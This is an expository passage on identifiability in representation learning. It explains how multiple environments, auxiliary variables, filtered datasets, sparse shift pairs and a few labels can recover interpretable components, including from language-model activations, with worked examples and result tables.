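Call each source of data an environment. Suppose the components are uncorrelated within each of two environments, and the encoder uses the same mixing matrix in both, D = [[1, 1], [0, 1]]. The components have variances 1 and 1 in the first environment and 4 and 1 in the second. The embeddings then have the covariance matrices

C₁ = [[2, 1], [1, 1]] and C₂ = [[5, 1], [1, 1]]

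Both matrices appeared in the earlier examples, and neither was enough to find the components. Whitening with C₁ left an unknown rotation, and PCA on C₂ blended the components. Together they determine D. If V₁ and V₂ are the diagonal matrices of the components' variances, then C₁ = DV₁Dᵀ and C₂ = DV₂Dᵀ, so

C₂C₁⁻¹ = D(V₂V₁⁻¹)D⁻¹ = [[4, −3], [0, 1]]

The eigenvectors of this matrix are (1, 0) and (1, 1), the columns of D. Its eigenvalues, 4 and 1, are the factors by which the two variances changed. Inverting D gives M = [[1, −1], [0, 1]], which makes both covariance matrices diagonal:

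MC₁Mᵀ = [[1, 0], [0, 1]] and MC₂Mᵀ = [[4, 0], [0, 1]]

This procedure, joint diagonalisation, uses only covariances. It therefore works even for Gaussian components, which a single environment determines only up to a rotation.

To recover the components from two environments, their variances have to change by different factors. If the variances go from 1 and 1 to 4 and 4, the covariance matrices of the data satisfy C₂ = 4C₁, so C₂C₁⁻¹ = 4I and every direction is an eigenvector. The blends (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and (z₁ − z₂)/√2 are also uncorrelated in both environments, and so are the blends given by any other rotation of the components. With ten components, two environments are enough if all ten factors differ. If two components share a factor, a third environment can separate them.

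In a finite sample, the factors must also differ by more than the sampling error. With 1,000 images per environment and D equal to the identity matrix, the estimated directions are typically off by one to three degrees when the factors are 4 and 1, and by about 20 degrees when they are 1.1 and 1.

Two environments aren't enough to test whether the assumptions hold, because for any two full-rank covariance matrices, some matrix M diagonalises both. Suppose the components in the example have a correlation of 0.5 in the first environment and none in the second. The calculation then returns multiples of the blends z₁ − 0.61z₂ and 0.15z₁ + z₂, which are uncorrelated in both environments. A third environment provides a check, since the correct M would also diagonalise its covariance matrix, whereas an M that produces blends like these generally wouldn't.

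### An auxiliary variable for nonlinear mixing

Changes in distribution can identify components even when the generating process is nonlinear. The impossibility theorem rules this out for a single fixed distribution. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning* (Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner, 2018) assumes each observation comes with an auxiliary variable u, such as a time index, the previous observation or a class label. *On Finite-Sample Identifiability of Contrastive Learning-Based Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2022) adds the example of a second view of the same item.

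The components must be independent for each value of u, though they may depend on each other in the data as a whole. If u is the hour of the day, daylight and traffic may both peak at noon, as long as they vary independently within each hour. The logarithm of the components' density given u is then a sum of terms q_i(z_i, u), one for each component.

To see how many values of u this takes, suppose that z and z′ both explain the data. We compare the log density at u with the log density at a reference value u₀. The map from z to z′ doesn't depend on u, so its contribution cancels, which leaves

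sum over i of [q_i(z_i, u) − q_i(z_i, u₀)] = sum over i of [q′_i(z′_i, u) − q′_i(z′_i, u₀)]

Now differentiate both sides with respect to two different entries of z′, z′_a and z′_b. The right side becomes zero because none of its terms contains both. The left side becomes a linear expression in 2K unknowns, two for each component z_i:

- the product of its derivatives with respect to z′_a and z′_b
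- its mixed second derivative with respect to both

Each additional value of u gives another equation with the same unknowns but different coefficients. If 2K of these equations are linearly independent, all the unknowns are zero, so no component depends on both z′_a and z′_b. Counting the reference value, this takes 2K + 1 values of u, or 21 for ten components. This result is weaker than Me = PSz because it recovers each component only up to its own invertible function.

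Zero-mean Gaussian components that change only in variance don't meet this condition, because the two coefficients for each component always change in proportion, so at most K equations are independent. Joint diagonalisation can recover the same components from two environments because it assumes linear mixing.

*The Incomplete Rosetta Stone Problem* (2019) describes a classifier trained to tell real pairs of x and u from pairs with shuffled values of u. This requires no labels beyond u. Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2020) use the same idea in a variational autoencoder, the iVAE, whose assumed distribution of codes depends on u.

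*Concept Modulation Models* (Yi, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows that many results of this kind rely on subtracting log densities. In its models, an observed attribute, such as an experimental treatment, selects the distribution of the components, and the components generate the data. The running example multiplies a base density by exp(f(a) · z), where f(a) is an unknown vector for each attribute value a. The differences between log densities are then linear in z, so K + 1 attribute values can be enough to determine the components up to an invertible linear map and a constant. If a trained encoder's outputs are already linear blends of the components, this result does not separate them.

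With fewer attribute values, recovery is partial. Four values give at most three independent differences, and only the part of z that lies along those directions is determined up to a linear map. The rest may be distorted arbitrarily. Changing only the means also limits recovery. In a model with Gaussian components of fixed unit variance, Yi and colleagues recover the effects of the treatments only up to a rotation or reflection.

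Some predictions don't require recovering the components. Suppose ten treatments can each be on or off, and the log density is, apart from a constant, a sum of terms for single treatments and pairs of treatments. The theory implies that the 56 combinations with at most two treatments on determine the distribution of the data for all 1,024. The theory doesn't cover interventions that fix a component at an exact value, because every component value must remain possible under every attribute. The work is purely theoretical, with no tests on trained models.

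### Datasets selected for a concept

Someone interested in five concepts may not want to recover a thousand components. Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Interpretable Concepts*, therefore recover only the chosen concepts. They start with an unfiltered dataset and add filtered ones, such as pictures of dark red objects. A concept's value y is a weighted sum of the components. A filter for the value b keeps an image with a probability proportional to

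exp(−(y − b)²/(2σ²))

so it allows some error. The components may have any distribution with a density, and the generating process may be nonlinear as long as it is differentiable and different components give different images.

A classifier trained to tell a filtered dataset from the unfiltered one learns the log-odds. With σ = 1, these are

−½(y − b)² + constant

The components' unknown distribution cancels because it appears in both datasets. The log-odds show how far y is from b, but not whether y is above or below b. A second filter for the same concept resolves this. If one filter has b = 1 and the other has b = 3, the difference between their log-odds is 2y plus a constant, which gives the concept's value up to scale and shift.

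Two filters per concept would require 2n filtered datasets for n concepts. Rajendran and colleagues prove that n + 1 are typically enough, because one dataset can select for several concepts at once. With two concepts, the first dataset could select for one concept, the second for the other, and the third for both. Adding the log-odds for the first two datasets and subtracting those for the third cancels the squares and leaves a linear function of the two concept values, provided the filters use different values of b.

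Five concepts therefore need seven datasets, including the unfiltered one. An iVAE-style proof would require 11 in the same setting, and recovering all of a thousand components would take about a thousand datasets, according to Rajendran and colleagues. For any two concepts, some dataset must select for the first and not the second. The user doesn't have to record which dataset selects for which concept, because this can be inferred from the data.

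Someone still has to do the filtering, and the filter must respond only to the intended concepts. Correlations already in the unfiltered data do no harm because they cancel. But if the people who collect red objects also prefer cars, the log-odds include that preference, and the theorem no longer applies.

Rajendran and colleagues tested the method on simulated data with two to four concepts and three to eight components. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) between true and learned concept values ranged from 0.86 to 0.98. They trained an encoder from scratch for these tests.

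One experiment used labelled pairs of true and false answers to steer the 7-billion-parameter language model LLaMA, assuming that the model already encoded truthfulness linearly. Accuracy on TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions rose from 25.7 to 29.5 per cent, compared with 28.8 per cent for the existing method of adding the average difference between true and false answers. The model's prediction loss also rose, from 2.16 to 2.61. The experiment tested steering, so it gives no evidence about whether the method recovers concepts from filtered datasets.

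### Pairs that differ in a few components

Pairs of examples allow a more direct comparison. Locatello, Poole and colleagues (2020) used pairs in which an unknown subset of the components changes and the rest stay exactly the same. Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, apply this idea to finished language models. If the encoding is linear and δ is the vector of changes in the components, the embeddings of a pair differ by

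e(second text) − e(first text) = Dδ

Components that don't change drop out of this equation. D may therefore have more columns than the embedding has dimensions, as long as the columns for components that change in at least one pair are linearly independent. A sparse shift autoencoder reconstructs these differences with a linear encoder and decoder, keeping the average number of changes per pair as small as possible.

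The components can be recovered even if every pair changes more than one of them. Suppose there are three components, and equal numbers of pairs change the first and second, the second and third, and the first and third. The true description has two non-zero entries per pair. If we replace δ₁ by δ₁ + δ₂, the new entry is non-zero in all three kinds of pair, and the average number of non-zero entries per pair rises to 2.33. The proof generalises this count. A blended entry is non-zero whenever any of its components changes, so it is non-zero more often than a single component is.

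The count works only under two conditions:

- For every component, the pairs that leave it unchanged must between them change all the others. Two components that always change together can't be separated.
- The sizes of the changes must vary continuously, so that changes in different components almost never cancel.

Yes-or-no concepts can violate the second condition. Suppose a quarter of the pairs switch on only the first of two concepts, a quarter switch on only the second, and half switch on both. The true description has 1.5 changes per pair. The blend δ₁ − δ₂ is zero whenever both concepts switch on, so a description using δ₁ − δ₂ and δ₂ has only 1.25 changes per pair, and the method ranks it above the true one.

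The theorem also assumes that we know how many components vary and how many change per pair on average. In training, Joshi and colleagues penalise the sum of absolute changes instead of the number of changes. In the language model experiments, they give the code as many entries as the embedding. When they made the code larger than the number of varying components, the MCC fell substantially, although steering became more accurate.

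The table shows each method's MCC on several datasets, using embeddings from the last layer of Gemma-2-2B. GemmaScope is a published collection of sparse autoencoders for this model, and the linear probe learns from concept labels.

| Data | Sparse shift autoencoder | GemmaScope | TopK autoencoder | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words in two languages | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Two yes-or-no concepts | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
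| Two correlated concepts | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.77 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 1.00 |
| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.90 |
| Biographies | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.97 |

The advantage is largest on the two correlated concepts, as the theory predicts, because correlation in the data does no harm if each concept sometimes changes alone. In that dataset each pair changed only one concept, which is the easiest case for the method. The first row is a weak test because only one concept varies, so there is nothing to unmix. The lead over GemmaScope is within the reported error on refusal and only slightly larger than the error on TruthfulQA, and the result for biographies had a spread of 0.21. The probe did better on all four real datasets.

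The directions also transferred to new words. A direction from English to French, learned from words for occupations, worked on words for household objects, where ordinary sparse autoencoders did no better than simple baselines. Joshi and colleagues also used a direction to steer the gender of people in generated text. The method had found this direction without labels, but they needed gender labels to identify it, by picking the decoder column that correlated best with them.

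### Matching known concepts with a few labels

Fokkema, van Erven and Magliacane (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Learning of Concepts with Theoretical Guarantees*, study how many labels are needed to match learned variables to concepts. They assume that an encoder has already separated the components, so that each learned variable is a function of one component. A person then labels some examples with the values of the concepts. For each concept, the method fits a regression on all the learned variables, with a penalty that favours using only one of them. It then chooses the best one-to-one matching between variables and concepts.

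The experiments used encoders trained with methods that use time or other extra information. One dataset simulates time series with ten components, and the other contains rendered images of objects under changing positions and lighting. The table shows the share of concepts that the linear version of the method matched to the wrong variable, and the variance it explained with 10,000 labelled examples.

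| Encoder and data | 10 labels | 20 labels | 100 labels | 1,000 labels | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DMS-VAE, time series | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 77% |
| iVAE, time series | 56% | 41% | 20% | 2% | 28% |
| CITRIS-VAE, images | 49% | 34% | 3% | 0% | 44% |
| iVAE, images | 45% | 24% | 0% | 0% | 48% |

A variable can be matched to the right concept and still capture it poorly. With 10,000 labels, the iVAE's variables for the time series were all matched correctly but explained only 28 per cent of the variance. More flexible regressions explained more on the images, up to 74 per cent for a neural network, but hardly helped on the time series. The remaining error there probably comes mostly from the encoder, which more labels can't correct.

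The theorem gives a number of labels that is enough for correct matching with high probability. This number grows only with the logarithm of the number of variables, so going from 10 variables to 1,000 less than doubles it. It is still much larger than the number needed in the experiments. If ten variables have correlations of at most 0.036, and each concept equals its standardised variable plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the theorem guarantees that about 2,500 labelled examples are enough for a 95 per cent chance of matching every concept correctly. The theorem also does not cover correlations above about 0.07, though Fokkema and colleagues found that the method still worked with much stronger ones.

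A small number of labels is enough only if the encoder has already unmixed the concepts. If the embedding is still a linear mixture of them, each concept needs a weight for every coordinate. With 768 coordinates, ordinary regression needs at least 768 labelled examples to determine those weights, even without noise. Assuming that the weights are sparse can't reduce this number if the mixture involves all the coordinates.

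### Whether the choice of data presupposes the concepts

Arguably, whoever selects the environments, pairs or filters has already decided which concepts the method will find. This is clearly true for filters and labels, since a person has to choose the concepts before collecting the data. The method adds a way to compute those concepts' values for new examples.

The choice of environments affects which concepts are recovered, even though no one has to choose a concept. In the rectangle example, suppose that width and height have variance one in two factories, with a correlation of 0.5 in the first and −0.5 in the second. Their sum has variance 3 in the first factory and 1 in the second, while their difference has variance 1 and then 3. The sum and difference are uncorrelated in both factories, so joint diagonalisation returns size and elongation. Adding more factories that differ only in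 this correlation would not change the result. If the factories instead differed in how much the width varied, with no correlation between width and height, the method would return width and height.

Nobody has to think of either description in advance, and the answer reflects a real difference between the factories. But it only describes what varies separately across these particular factories. Different factories could favour the other description, even if the encoder and every individual rectangle stayed the same.

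Pairs raise the same problem. If each pair of rectangles differs only in size or only in proportions, the sparse description uses size and elongation. If each pair differs only in width or only in height, it uses width and height. Joshi and colleagues argue that people needn't construct pairs, because any two texts from an ordinary dataset will do. That would largely answer the objection, but random pairs often break the theorem's conditions. Practically no random pair leaves a continuous component, such as the strength of a text's sentiment, unchanged. In a varied collection, the components that change across pairs may also outnumber the dimensions.

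Random pairing can work if each component is exactly zero in most texts and varies continuously in the rest, so it relies on the same sparsity assumption as ordinary sparse autoencoders. The experiments on real data don't show whether random pairing works, because they used existing benchmarks with deliberately contrasting pairs.

With a few labels, a user can tell whether a method has learned a different description from the one they have in mind. Suppose it has learned the size and elongation of rectangles, which are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and someone labels the rectangles' widths. The learned variable that best matches width explains only half the variance in width, however many labels there are. A regression on both variables explains all of it, so the method has captured the information about width but represents it along different axes. The labels can't establish that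 width is a truer component than size.
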